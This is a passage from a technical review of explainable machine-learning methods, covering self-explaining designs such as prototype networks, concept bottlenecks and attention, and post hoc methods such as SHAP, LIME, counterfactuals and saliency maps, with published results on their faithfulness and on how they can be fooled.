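Ji and colleagues describe this model as a pioneer of its type. Many later designs in their 2025 survey use the same formula but constrain the scores differently, for example by requiring most of them to be zero. This fits the algebra above, since only the constraint can give the scores meaning.

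### Prototype networks

A concept can also be a similarity to a stored example. ProtoPNet, a network from 2019, classifies a photograph of a bird by comparing patches of it with patches from training images, so that its explanation reads roughly "this head looks like that head". The network turns each patch into a list of numbers z and compares it with a prototype p, another such list:

similarity = log[(‖z − p‖ + 1) / (‖z − p‖ + ε)]

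Here ‖z − p‖ is the distance between the two lists and ε is a tiny constant. If ε is 0.0001, the score is 9.2 for a perfect match, 3.9 at a distance of 0.02 and 0.7 at a distance of 1. The network takes each prototype's highest score in the image and combines these scores into a prediction. Near the end of training, it replaces each prototype with the closest patch from a training image of the prototype's class, so that people can view it.

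The last step is readable, but the network measures distance between lists of numbers it computes, while people judge likeness by eye. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested whether the two agree. They trained three such networks on a standard set of 200 bird species and changed pixels by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, too little for a person to notice. In their examples, a prototype that had matched a bird's head now matched its stomach, with a higher score in one case, and the networks still named the species correctly.

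In their other experiment, which needed no attacker, they saved the training images of half the species as heavily compressed JPEG files, as might happen if the pictures came from different sources. The similarity scores dropped sharply when the networks received uncompressed test images of those species, even though these look almost the same to a person. The networks had evidently learned to use the compression. A reader looking at the matched patches would have seen two birds' heads and no sign that compression affected the scores.

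Hoffmann and colleagues show individual failures but give no overall failure rate. They think the flaw matters less for images of birds, where people notice an absurd match, than for medical images, where people may not. Training on altered images made the networks more robust but less accurate.

A single patch is also ambiguous, because the match could be about colour, texture or shape. *This Looks Like Those* (2023) shows several patches for each prototype and reports comparable accuracy. Seeing what the patches have in common helps people guess what the prototype stands for, but patches from compressed images would also have compression artefacts in common. Prototypes are still one of the five families of self-explaining models in Ji and colleagues' 2025 survey, alongside attribution, functions, concepts and rules.

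### Concept bottlenecks

Rather than leave people to guess what a learned concept means, a concept bottleneck model uses concepts that people have named in advance:

c = h(x), then ŷ = f(c)

A network h turns the image x into scores c for concepts such as "yellow wing", and a simple function f, often a weighted sum, predicts the class ŷ from those scores alone. Training uses images that people have labelled with both class and concepts. The explanation consists of the concept scores and their weights. A user who sees that the network got a concept wrong can correct its score and get a new prediction without retraining.

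All of this assumes that the score for "yellow wing" carries information about yellow wings and nothing else. When it carries more, researchers call the problem leakage. Suppose there are two equally common species, A and B, and half the birds in each have yellow wings. The true concept is then useless for telling them apart. But a network could give these scores:

| | Yellow wing | No yellow wing |
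|---|---|---|
| Species A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Species B | 0.8 | 0.1 |

If we count any score above 0.5 as "yellow", the network is right about the wing's color every time. The exact score also identifies the species every time.

Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, measure this with a score from earlier work:

leakage = I(c; y)/H(y) − I(c*; y)/H(y), or zero if that is negative

H(y) is the uncertainty about the class y. I(c; y) is how much of that uncertainty the predicted concept c removes, and I(c*; y) is how much the true concept c* removes. In the example, the predicted concept removes all the uncertainty and the true concept removes none, so the leakage is 1, the maximum.

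Real models behave like this when there are too few concepts for the task. One of the benchmark's datasets has 158 classes but only 40 concepts, all parts of objects. A predictor given the true concepts was right only about 12% of the time. "Hard" bottlenecks, which pass on only a yes or no for each concept, reached 9% to 10%. "Soft" ones, which can pass on more detailed values, reached 71% to 75%, close to the 77% of an ordinary network. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as accuracy beyond what the true concepts allow. By that measure, the best soft model leaked about 63 percentage points, so most of its accuracy did not come from the concepts in its explanation.

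Concept accuracy did not reveal the problem, since it was 98% or 99% for every model on that dataset. Alshami and colleagues suggest that high concept accuracy probably limits leakage. It may do so on average, but the wing example shows that leakage can still occur when concept accuracy is high.

The bird photographs have many more concepts per class. On these, the hard models matched an ordinary network's accuracy of about 73% and showed almost no leakage. So a strict bottleneck need not reduce accuracy if the concepts cover what the task requires.

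Leakage can put unrelated information into a concept. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes a basketball team's name in the concept "young" and uses it to help classify a person as male. Leakage also undermines corrections. If a user changes a concept's score from 0.8 to 1, the leaked information disappears, and the prediction may get worse even though the concept is now right.

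A low leakage score doesn't prove that an explanation is good. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs and found average leakage of 0.05 to 0.11 for three and 0.002 for the fourth. The fourth scored lowest because it predicts the class directly from the image, without using its concepts.

The network may also detect a concept from the wrong part of the picture. Alshami and colleagues measured how much of the evidence for each concept fell inside the region that people had marked for it. For the original type of bottleneck, tested on birds, the share was 28%, 65% or 22%, depending on which post hoc method they used to locate the evidence. On a dataset with smaller object parts, every model scored below 10% with every method, so the poor result there seems reliable. Still, it is awkward that checking a model built to explain itself requires a post hoc explanation, and that the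 choice of method matters so much.

Researchers disagree about how bad leakage is. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that some models deliberately include a side channel that lets the final step use information outside the concepts, and that closing it can substantially reduce accuracy. That is a fair reason to allow a side channel, but the concepts are then only part of the explanation. Other work tries to prevent leakage. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) proposes a design that models how concepts depend on one another. The paper found no sign of leakage in that design, but strong leakage in an earlier one that needs no concept labels.

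### Built-in physical structure

In physics, a designer can tie a network's output to an equation as well as a name. Suppose a network has to predict the motion of a pendulum from its position q and momentum p. Instead of predicting the motion directly, it can learn a single quantity, the energy H(q, p), and the motion then follows from Hamilton's equations:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

The model then conserves energy whatever the network has learned, because by the chain rule H changes at the rate (∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q), which is zero. For a single pendulum, a physicist can plot H and see a valley where the pendulum hangs straight down. The plot and the equations together form the explanation.

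The guarantee applies only to the H that the network has learned, which may be wrong. If the real pendulum has friction, the design itself is wrong, because these equations don't allow it to lose energy. For a system of a thousand particles, nobody can plot H, so the physicist knows what the network's output represents but not how the network computes it.

In their 2026 review, Gambhir and colleagues define intrinsic methods broadly, as building structural constraints or domain knowledge into a model. Their example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Its design draws on the fact that parts of a protein that sit close together tend to have correlated histories of mutation. A biochemist can understand that principle, but the reviewers still consider the model extremely difficult to interpret.

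### Attention

Text has no conservation laws, and for some years the most popular built-in explanation for it was attention. A network first turns the words into lists of numbers h₁, h₂ and so on, one for each position. It gives each position a score sₜ and converts the scores into weights:

αₜ = exp(sₜ) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …]

The weights are positive and add up to 1. The network predicts from the weighted average α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + …, and the explanation is the text with the high-weight words highlighted. This is the self-explaining formula with a constraint on the weights. The constraint limits their size but doesn't ensure that a word's weight reflects its influence on the prediction.

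Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, checked how closely attention weights ranked words in the same order as the output's gradients, a standard measure of each word's influence. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the average ranged across datasets from 0.08 to 0.47 for recurrent networks and from 0.48 to 0.84 for simpler networks that process each word separately.

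In a recurrent network, the hidden state h₅ contains information from the words around the fifth word and potentially from the entire text, so a high weight on position 5 doesn't apply to the fifth word alone.

They also searched for different weights that would leave the prediction unchanged. In one hostile film review, the network put a high weight on "waste". Moving that weight to "was" gave the same strongly negative prediction. Shuffling the weights at random typically changed the output by 0.006. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) summarises a related study by Serrano and Smith, in which setting the highest weight to zero often left the prediction unchanged.

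Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that these substitute weights came from outside the network, which had been trained to produce its own. They also argued that attention offers one possible explanation, which the existence of others doesn't refute. On two news tasks, networks forced to weight all positions equally did almost as well as those with learned attention, so the learned weights could explain little about how the networks performed these tasks.

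For the other tasks, they gave the weights from a trained recurrent network to a much simpler model that processes each word in isolation. They also trained a rival network to make similar predictions with very different weights, and gave those weights to the simpler model too. The scores below are F1, which combines the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right.

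| Source of the simple model's weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short reviews | Long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Rival network | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped a model that had not produced them, so they are not arbitrary. The rival model's weights were clearly worse on three of the four tasks but just as good on anaemia. The anaemia result supports Jain and Wallace's worry that two conflicting explanations can be equally well supported.

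The two papers seem to answer different questions. Wiegreffe and Pinter's table is good evidence that attention finds words that matter to the task. It doesn't show whether those words produced this network's prediction, and on that question Jain and Wallace's doubts about recurrent networks largely stand. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) found no definitive theoretical support for either side. The 2025 survey by Ji and colleagues still includes attention among self-interpreting designs.

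### When the model selects its own evidence

Jain and Wallace saw more promise in networks that select a few inputs and discard the rest, because the selected inputs are then responsible for the output by construction. Self-explaining graph networks work this way. A graph is a set of nodes and links, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule, and the model has two parts:

f(G) = g(e(G))

The extractor e picks out a small part of the graph G as the explanation, and the classifier g predicts from that part alone. So it seems the explanation must contain the reason for the prediction.

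Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, show that a self-explaining model's explanation need not reveal the basis for its answer. In their example, a model must tell whether a graph has more blue nodes than red ones. Every graph also contains one green node and one violet node. An extractor can count the red and blue nodes, then pass the violet node to the classifier if there are more blue ones and the green node otherwise. The classifier answers yes if it receives the violet node and no if it receives the green one. The model is always right, but the node it gives as its explanation appears in every graph and has no bearing on whether blue nodes outnumber red ones.

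This is a purer form of leakage, in which the choice of explanation encodes the answer. Azzolin and colleagues prove that such a solution can reach the best possible accuracy in five published designs, so high accuracy doesn't rule it out. They also deliberately trained three designs on four datasets to produce useless explanations, such as background pixels for handwritten digits or punctuation for film reviews. In 11 of the 12 cases the explanations closely matched the intended ones, and accuracy barely fell. A company could use this method to hide a model's reliance on a protected characteristic.

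The problem also arose in ordinary training, without deliberate manipulation. To detect it, the researchers put back various pieces of the graph that the explanation had left out. If an explanation is sufficient, this shouldn't change the prediction, so they rejected an explanation if any of up to 50 such attempts did.

| Design | Task | Accuracy | Explanations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSAT | Handwritten digits | 94.7% | 2.4% |
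| SMGNN | Handwritten digits | 86.8% | 99.5% |
| GSAT | Molecules that cause mutations | 80.6% | 64.5% |
| SMGNN | Molecules that cause mutations | 77.9% | 75.2% |
| GSAT | Film reviews | 84.0% | 0.0% |
| SMGNN | Film reviews | 83.0% | 4.3% |

On images of digits, GSAT picked out the digit itself, while SMGNN highlighted background pixels. On reviews, SMGNN picked out emotional words, as one would hope. GSAT's perfect score on reviews is misleading because it returned the entire review as its explanation, which left nothing to put back. The test can't detect this kind of padding. A good explanation can also fail the test if the altered graph is so unusual that this alone changes the prediction.

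Older tests are worse at catching useless explanations. A common one removes everything outside the explanation and checks that the prediction stays the same. In the coloured example, a graph with only the green node has zero red and zero blue nodes. Blue doesn't outnumber red, so the extractor selects the green node again, the prediction stays the same, and the explanation passes. On models manipulated to behave like this example, where every explanation is useless, the common test rejected 12% to 32% of the explanations. The new test rejected 48% or 49%, and about 65% with more attempts.

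In 2020, Jacovi and Goldberg called for designers to test built-in explanations for faithfulness in the same way as post hoc ones. They also advised against asking people whether an explanation looks right, because that measures how convincing it is. Azzolin and colleagues found support for this. They trained networks whose explanations closely matched the evidence human annotators had marked as correct, but the networks also relied on features that the explanations left out.

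Jacovi and Goldberg don't expect any method to be perfectly faithful, and they think a single counterexample is a poor reason to discard one. They would rather establish how faithful a method is for a particular model, task and range of inputs. Given these results, it is reasonable to rely on GSAT's explanations for digits, but not on most of its explanations for molecules.

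## Explaining a trained model after the fact

Most trained models, unlike GSAT, give only a prediction, and the people who want an explanation often can't replace the model. Post hoc methods work with the existing model, and many only need to run it on chosen inputs and record the outputs. These methods differ in which inputs they use and how they summarise the results, and most of their failures come from one of these two choices.

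### Shapley values

In game theory, Shapley values divide a team's winnings among its players. For a model, the players are the features and the winnings are the prediction. The share of feature i is the average amount that it adds to the output when it joins the features already present:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of features, and the sum covers every set S of features that leaves out i. |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the model's output when only those features are present. The first bracket is the fraction of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

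Suppose a model gives patients a risk score of x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂, where x₁ is 1 if the patient takes drug 1 and 0 otherwise, and x₂ does the same for drug 2. For a patient who takes both, the calculation goes as follows, with 0 standing for an absent feature:

1. With neither drug, the score is 0.
2. With one drug, the score is 1.
3. With both drugs, the score is 4.
4. Drug 1 therefore adds 1 if it comes first and 3 if it comes second. Each order has a weight of ½, so its share is 2. By symmetry, drug 2 also gets 2.

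A second model has a score of 2x₁ + 2x₂. Each drug adds 2 to the score in either order, so the shares are again 2 and 2.

| | x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂ | 2x₁ + 2x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Score with both drugs | 4 | 4 |
| Shapley values | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 |
| Score after stopping one drug | 1 | 2 |

A doctor who sees only the shares can't tell which calculation the model did. The difference matters because stopping one drug cuts the score by three quarters in the first model, where half of the score comes from combining the drugs, but only by half in the second.

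Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that Shapley values are the only way to divide a prediction among features that has three properties. The shares and a constant base value add up to the prediction. An absent feature gets a share of zero. If the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its share doesn't fall. This is a good reason to prefer Shapley values to other ways of dividing a prediction. But any division into one share per feature can hide how the features combine, as the two drug models show.

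Most models can't run with a feature missing, so v(S) needs a definition. In Lundberg and Lee's version, called SHAP, v(S) is the average prediction over cases that have the known values. Suppose a model's output is x₁, and in the data x₂ always equals x₁, with 0 and 1 equally common. The average output is 0.5. For a case where both features are 1, learning either value raises the expected output to 1, so SHAP splits the increase of 0.5 equally and gives x₂ a share of 0.25, even though the model never uses x₂.

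A common shortcut is to vary the features as if they were independent. In this example, it gives x₁ the full 0.5 and x₂ nothing, which correctly describes the model. But the method has to run the model on cases that never occur, where x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0. Nobody has checked how the model behaves on such cases, and someone who wants to distort the explanation can exploit them.

The exact calculation also takes a lot of computation, since 30 features have over a billion subsets. *Explaining Predictions* describes an estimate that avoids this. It mixes feature values from the case in question and a randomly drawn case, runs the model with feature i taken first from the case in question and then from the random one, and averages the difference over many mixtures.

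### Local linear approximation

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which explains one prediction by fitting a simple model to the opaque model's behaviour nearby. Wellawatte and colleagues' explanation of solubility predictions used the same idea. For a text, LIME works like this:

1. Represent the text as a list of words, each present or absent.
2. Make thousands of copies with random words removed.
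3. Run the model on every copy.
4. Give each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets the size of the neighbourhood.
5. Fit a weighted sum of at most K words to the model's outputs, so that the closest copies count most.

The weights of the K words are the explanation. For images, the method greys out patches instead of removing words.

LIME can reveal flaws in a model that its test score doesn't show. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that separated online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. The explanation of one prediction gave high weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The classifier would probably have done much worse on text from other sources.

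The explanation depends on the size of the neighbourhood, and often no size is obviously right. Suppose the model computes x³ and the case is x = 1. If the nearby points follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best straight line has a slope of 3.03. If the standard deviation is 1, the slope is 6. Both lines are correct fits, but the second makes the feature look about twice as important. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook several such sources of uncertainty in fitting a LIME explanation.

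Some behaviour can't be explained in this format. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies sepia-toned photographs as retro, which no set of patches can explain because the tone covers the whole picture. If the model is strongly nonlinear even close to the case being explained, no weighted sum will match it well, though a user can measure the mismatch on the altered copies.

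One remedy is to fit a short formula instead of a weighted sum. *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) compared this approach with LIME on eight standard datasets and found that the formulas consistently matched the network's outputs more closely. But a formula with several nonlinear terms is harder to read than a list of weights.

### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed them for automated decisions about people, who may want to understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time. In the standard example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused a loan because of annual income, zip code and assets, but would have offered it if the income had been $45,000.

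To find a counterfactual, a program searches for the closest input x′ to the applicant's input x that gets a different decision:

minimise distance(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

Suppose a bank adds an applicant's income to half of their savings, both in thousands of dollars, and lends if the total is at least 50. An applicant with an income of 40 and savings of 4 has a total of 42. Raising income to 48 would be enough, and so would raising savings to 20. Income would have to rise by 8 and savings by 16, so the income change looks closer. But if the distance measure treats a dollar of income as three times as hard to obtain as a dollar of savings, the savings change is closer.

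Both statements are true, and anyone with access to the model can check them by running it on the changed input. This is an advantage over LIME and Shapley values, whose scores can mislead even when calculated correctly. But a counterfactual leaves out a lot. An applicant who hears only about income doesn't learn that savings would also have helped, or that the model uses the zip code. The statement also holds only if everything else stays the same, and a person who changes jobs to earn more may also change address.

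### Surrogates and distilled equations

A surrogate is a readable second model, such as a small tree or a formula, trained to reproduce the first model's outputs. It explains the whole first model instead of one prediction. If the goal were only to get a readable model, it would be simpler to train one on the original data.

The main reason to use the network first, according to *Explaining Predictions*, is that a trained network can label unlimited new points. A laboratory that has measured the solubility of only 500 compounds can train a network on them, get predictions for a million other molecules, and fit the surrogate to those predictions. The predictions are also free of random measurement error, although the network may have learned some of that error in training. *Neural Symbollic Regression Using Deep Learning and Sparse Modelling* (2026) uses a network only as a smooth approximation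 of noisy data, then extracts an equation from it in a separate step.

The new labels can't add information about solubility that the network lacks. Where the network is wrong, the surrogate learns the error, and far from the original 500 compounds the labels may be worthless. Extra labels did help Tan and colleagues, because they trained their networks on physical laws as well as data. They used only ten points from each of three physical systems, such as heat spreading along a rod, and penalised predictions that broke the governing equation. The networks then generated further points, and a search for formulas recovered the exact solution in every case.

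That search is symbolic regression, which Jung and colleagues used to find a formula for ions in water. A typical program works as follows:

1. It starts with several populations of formulas.
2. It repeatedly picks a few formulas at random, copies one of the best, and alters the copy by changing, adding or removing an operation, or by swapping parts with another formula.
3. It records the most accurate formula found at each length.
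4. It selects the formula with the highest value of ln(previous error / new error) / added length.

For example, suppose the best formulas of lengths 5, 7 and 9 have errors of 0.10, 0.01 and 0.009. The step from 5 to 7 scores 1.15 and the step from 7 to 9 scores 0.05, so the program selects the formula of length 7.

The number of possible formulas grows rapidly with the number of inputs. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) reduced the search by fitting formulas separately to two parts of a graph network. One part computes a message for each pair of particles. The network adds up the messages each particle receives, and the other part converts the total into the particle's acceleration. If each part has a billion candidate formulas, searching for both at once involves 10¹⁸ combinations, while searching separately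 involves only two billion candidates. The researchers then replaced the network's parts with the formulas and refitted the constants to the data.

The researchers tested the method on simulated particles with known force laws and recovered many of the laws, but only when they kept the messages small. For a force that falls with the square of distance in two dimensions, when they limited the number of message components or penalised their size, the true forces accounted for 99% of the variation in the messages. Without either restriction, the figure was 0.4%. So although the distillation happened after training, its success depended on design choices made beforehand, much like those in a self-explaining model.

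Cranmer and colleagues also tried a problem with no known answer. They wanted to predict the density of matter around each of 215,854 simulated halos, which are clumps of dark matter, from the properties of neighbouring halos. The distilled formula had an average error of 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula designed by hand. Heavy and nearby neighbours count most in the distilled formula, which makes physical sense.

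They then repeated the training without the densest 20% of halos and tested both models on those:

| Model | Error on training halos | Error on the densest halos |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Distilled formula | 0.081 | 0.089 |

The formula is clearly more accurate than the network it came from on the densest halos, so it must be an unfaithful explanation of the network there. A faithful copy would have had the same large error. Tan and colleagues found a similar pattern with a chaotic system. The network was more accurate on its training trajectory, but the distilled equations were more accurate on average over 200 new ones. In both cases it makes more sense to discard the network and use the distilled formula or equations as a self-explaining model.

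Distillation doesn't always work. Tan and colleagues note that a network may spread one relationship over several of its parts, so that no part has a meaningful formula. Some researchers skip the network and search the data directly for an equation. In *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (Saveliev, Holt and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes terms for the equation, and the program keeps those whose removal would increase the prediction error most. The resulting equation makes the predictions itself, so it doesn't have to match another model.

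### Checking saliency maps on a random network

For images, the most familiar post hoc explanation is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that influenced the output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each pixel changes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposed a basic test for these maps. A network's weights contain everything it has learned, so replacing them with random numbers should change any map that explains the network. The gradient of the model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is (w₁, w₂), which passes because it changes whenever the weights do.

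The researchers randomised the weights either progressively through the layers until none of the original weights remained, or in only one layer at a time. In another test, they compared a normally trained network with one trained on shuffled labels, which contain no real information about the classes. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes how they measured the similarity of two maps, for example by comparing their pixel rankings. Two popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, were largely insensitive to what the network had learned. Their maps can look convincing because they pick out the outlines of objects, which are in the picture whatever the network does.

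*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) counters that the result depends on the images. If a picture contains only one object, a trained network and a random one may both produce maps of that object. The paper therefore used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this check because it highlighted the relevant object for the trained network and gave a visibly different map for the random one.

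The objection seems a fair defence of the method in general, but users usually look at ordinary photographs, where the original failure still applies. Neither test can show that a map is correct, because nobody knows what the correct map is.

Even a map that depends on the network in the right way may show only which parts of an image the network used, not how it used them. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows two maps for one photograph of a dog. One explains the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute", yet they look essentially the same.

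### Fooling an explainer on purpose

LIME and the common shortcut for computing SHAP values run the model on altered inputs, many of which look unlike real ones. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) used this difference to hide a biased model. They trained a classifier to recognise altered inputs and send them to a harmless model, while real cases still went to the biased one.

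Suppose a lender wants to reject people by zip code. An explainer might test the lender's system on an invented applicant who is 20 years old and has worked for 30 years. The system detects that this applicant is impossible and judges the case by income alone. Because most of the explainer's test cases are like this, it attributes the decisions to income, while the system still judges every real applicant by zip code.

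One test used data from COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. Slack and colleagues measured how often LIME and SHAP ranked each feature among the three most important, and showed that their attack could fool both methods. Later work, such as *SHLIME* (2025), looks for defences. An obvious defence is to create only realistic inputs, but this brings back the problem with correlated features, where a feature the model never uses can get half the credit.

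An organisation may be able to get the explanation it wants without cheating. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, point out that a bank and a rejected applicant have opposing interests. The bank can choose the method, the neighbourhood and the baseline, and then report whichever legitimate explanation is hardest to challenge. In the loan example, it could mention income and omit the zip code.

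An outside examiner could check that the explanation is consistent with the decision, but other explanations could be consistent with it too. Bordt and colleagues conclude that examiners would do better to test the decisions directly, for instance by comparing the outcomes of similar applicants. They see more use for post hoc explanations where everyone involved has the same goal, as in debugging or scientific research.

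### Disagreement between methods

Accurate methods can also give different results for the same model. For the first drug model, the gradient at x₁ = x₂ = 1 is 3 for each drug, while the Shapley values are 2 and 2. The gradients add up to 6 although the score is 4, because they measure the effect of a small change and don't divide up the total. The second model has the same Shapley values, but its gradient is 2 for each drug, so only the gradients distinguish the two models here.

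*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) cites a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that standard attribution methods, including SHAP, can do no better than random guessing when people use them to infer how a neural network behaves. The drug models show how this can happen. Someone who sees the shares 2 and 2 can only guess whether the score would fall to 1 or to 2 without one of the drugs, but running the model without that drug answers the question. This is consistent with Bilodeau and colleagues' finding that methods designed for a specific question can be much more reliable than general-purpose ones.

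Oh also cites work showing that, for most models that are at all complex, finding an explanation that is both readable and guaranteed to match the model is typically NP-hard or worse, so no known method is fast in every large case. This limits what can be guaranteed but leaves open how good an approximate explanation can be in practice.

### Scientific data with known answers

*Towards Understanding Sensitive and Decisive Patterns in Explainable AI* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2024) compares post hoc and self-explaining methods on data for which scientists already know the right answer. It tests eight post hoc and five self-explaining methods on four datasets from particle physics and biochemistry, using three types of network, each trained from ten different random starting points. Every method scored the importance of each point in the input, such as an atom or a detector signal.

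The researchers distinguish two kinds of pattern that an explanation might find. A decisive pattern is the part of the input that determines the answer according to the science. A sensitive pattern is the part that most affects a particular network's prediction. In the SynMol dataset, two chemical groups determine a molecule's label, so the atoms in those groups are the decisive pattern. The table gives the chance that a method scores a decisive atom above a non-decisive one in SynMol, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

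| Method | Route | EGNN network | DGCNN network | Point Transformer network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRI-Gaussian | Self-explaining | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| VGIB | Self-explaining | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| CIGA | Self-explaining | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| SubgraphX | Post hoc | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| GNNLRP | Post hoc | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| PGExplainer | Post hoc | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| GNNExplainer | Post hoc | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.26 |

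No post hoc method does well on all three types of network, and the best one varies by column. GNNExplainer's score of 0.26 is worse than guessing, so it tends to highlight the wrong atoms. Self-explaining designs aren't reliably better, since LRI-Gaussian is excellent but CIGA is close to guessing. The specific method therefore matters more than whether it is self-explaining or post hoc.

Across all four datasets, LRI-Gaussian or its close relative LRI-Bern found the decisive pattern best in ten of the 12 combinations of dataset and network type. A post hoc method did best in the other two, by less than one percentage point. But the LRI designs had some advantages. They were the only methods made for this type of network, so Zhu and colleagues had to adapt the others, and the datasets came from the same earlier work as the LRI designs.

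A poor score in this comparison doesn't prove that an explanation is unfaithful. Zhu and colleagues checked how strongly the networks' predictions depended on the decisive points and found that the dependence was often weak, even though some networks were up to 98% accurate. It also varied a lot between networks that differed only in their random initialization. A faithful explanation of a network with weak dependence would highlight the other points that the network uses.

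The researchers then averaged each post hoc method's scores over ten networks trained for the same task. This improved the match with the decisive patterns by 7% to 13% on average, depending on the dataset. For PGExplainer on the DGCNN networks, the score in the table rose from 0.50 to 0.95. Running an explainer ten times on a single network helped much less. Much of the error therefore came from peculiarities of individual networks, which averaging cancelled out. The averaged scores reflect the chemistry better, but they no longer explain any one network.

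### Whether an explanation can be faithful

Rudin argues that explanations of opaque models "must be wrong". An explanation that matched everything the model computes would be equivalent to the model, and people could use it instead, so an explanation worth having alongside the model must differ from it somewhere. Rudin adds that if an explanation matches the model 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and a user who can't tell which cases are wrong can't trust it for any particular case.

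The first step holds for surrogates meant to reproduce the whole model. Ribeiro and colleagues largely accept this, so they designed LIME to match the model only near one case. But the step doesn't apply to explanations that describe only part of the model's behavior. For example, the statement that an income of $45,000 would have got the loan is incomplete, but it is true of the model and far simpler than the model.

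A user can also run both models on the case at hand and see whether they agree, which makes the 90% figure less damaging. Rudin's stronger point is that two models can agree on every prediction for different reasons. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores from COMPAS and concluded that COMPAS depended on race, even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race. Its scores don't seem to follow a straight line, and race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a linear model could use race to make up for the curve it can't fit. A defendant might hear that race caused a high score when the program had only used age and past offences. Rudin would call such results "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations.

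One philosophical reply compares post hoc explanations with idealised scientific models. Physicists describe balls rolling without friction and gases whose molecules take up no space. These descriptions are deliberately false in places, but people learn a great deal from them about real balls and gases. On this view, LIME's weighted sum is an idealised model of a network. It can help people understand the network without matching all its outputs or computing them in the same way.

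This shows that an inaccurate explanation can still be useful. But an idealisation is safe to use only if people know roughly where it fails. An engineer knows that friction can be ignored for a steel ball on a short ramp but not for a car's brakes. Someone who receives a LIME explanation usually doesn't know this about the network, and the x³ example shows how much the explanation can depend on a setting they may never see. The comparison with physics seems most convincing when the explanation comes with a measure of its fit and the range over which it applies.

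Oh instead defends post hoc explanations as a source of hypotheses that researchers can test by experiment. The defence covers scientific models that researchers can freely inspect and run, and Oh accepts that the explanations are approximate. A chemist who follows up the solubility network's explanation by altering the ester group in the laboratory learns something about the molecule, however roughly the explanation matched the network.

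This is a good answer for researchers, but it doesn't help the defendant, who wants to know what the program actually did. A judge who reads an explanation of a risk score can't rerun the case to see what would have happened. Rudin's argument is explicitly about high-stakes decisions and Oh's is about research, so both can be largely right.

### From the model to the world

Scientists often want an explanation of a model because they hope it will also explain the phenomenon the model predicts. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that it might not, even if both the model and the explanation are perfect. Researchers test the model by comparing its predictions with real outcomes, and they test the explanation by comparing it with the model. Neither test measures how the phenomenon produces its outcomes,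 so passing both can't show that the model works the way the phenomenon does.

They illustrate the argument with three cases, the first of which is real. DeGrave and colleagues (2021) studied networks that detected a viral infection from chest X-rays and did well on held-out images. Saliency maps highlighted the edges of the images and the markers that show left and right. Swapping the marker between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size, so the maps were faithful. The positive and negative images came from different sources with different markers, and the networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals. The maps didn't distinguish the markers from real signs of disease, so people had to rely on knowing where the images came from and what radiologists look for.

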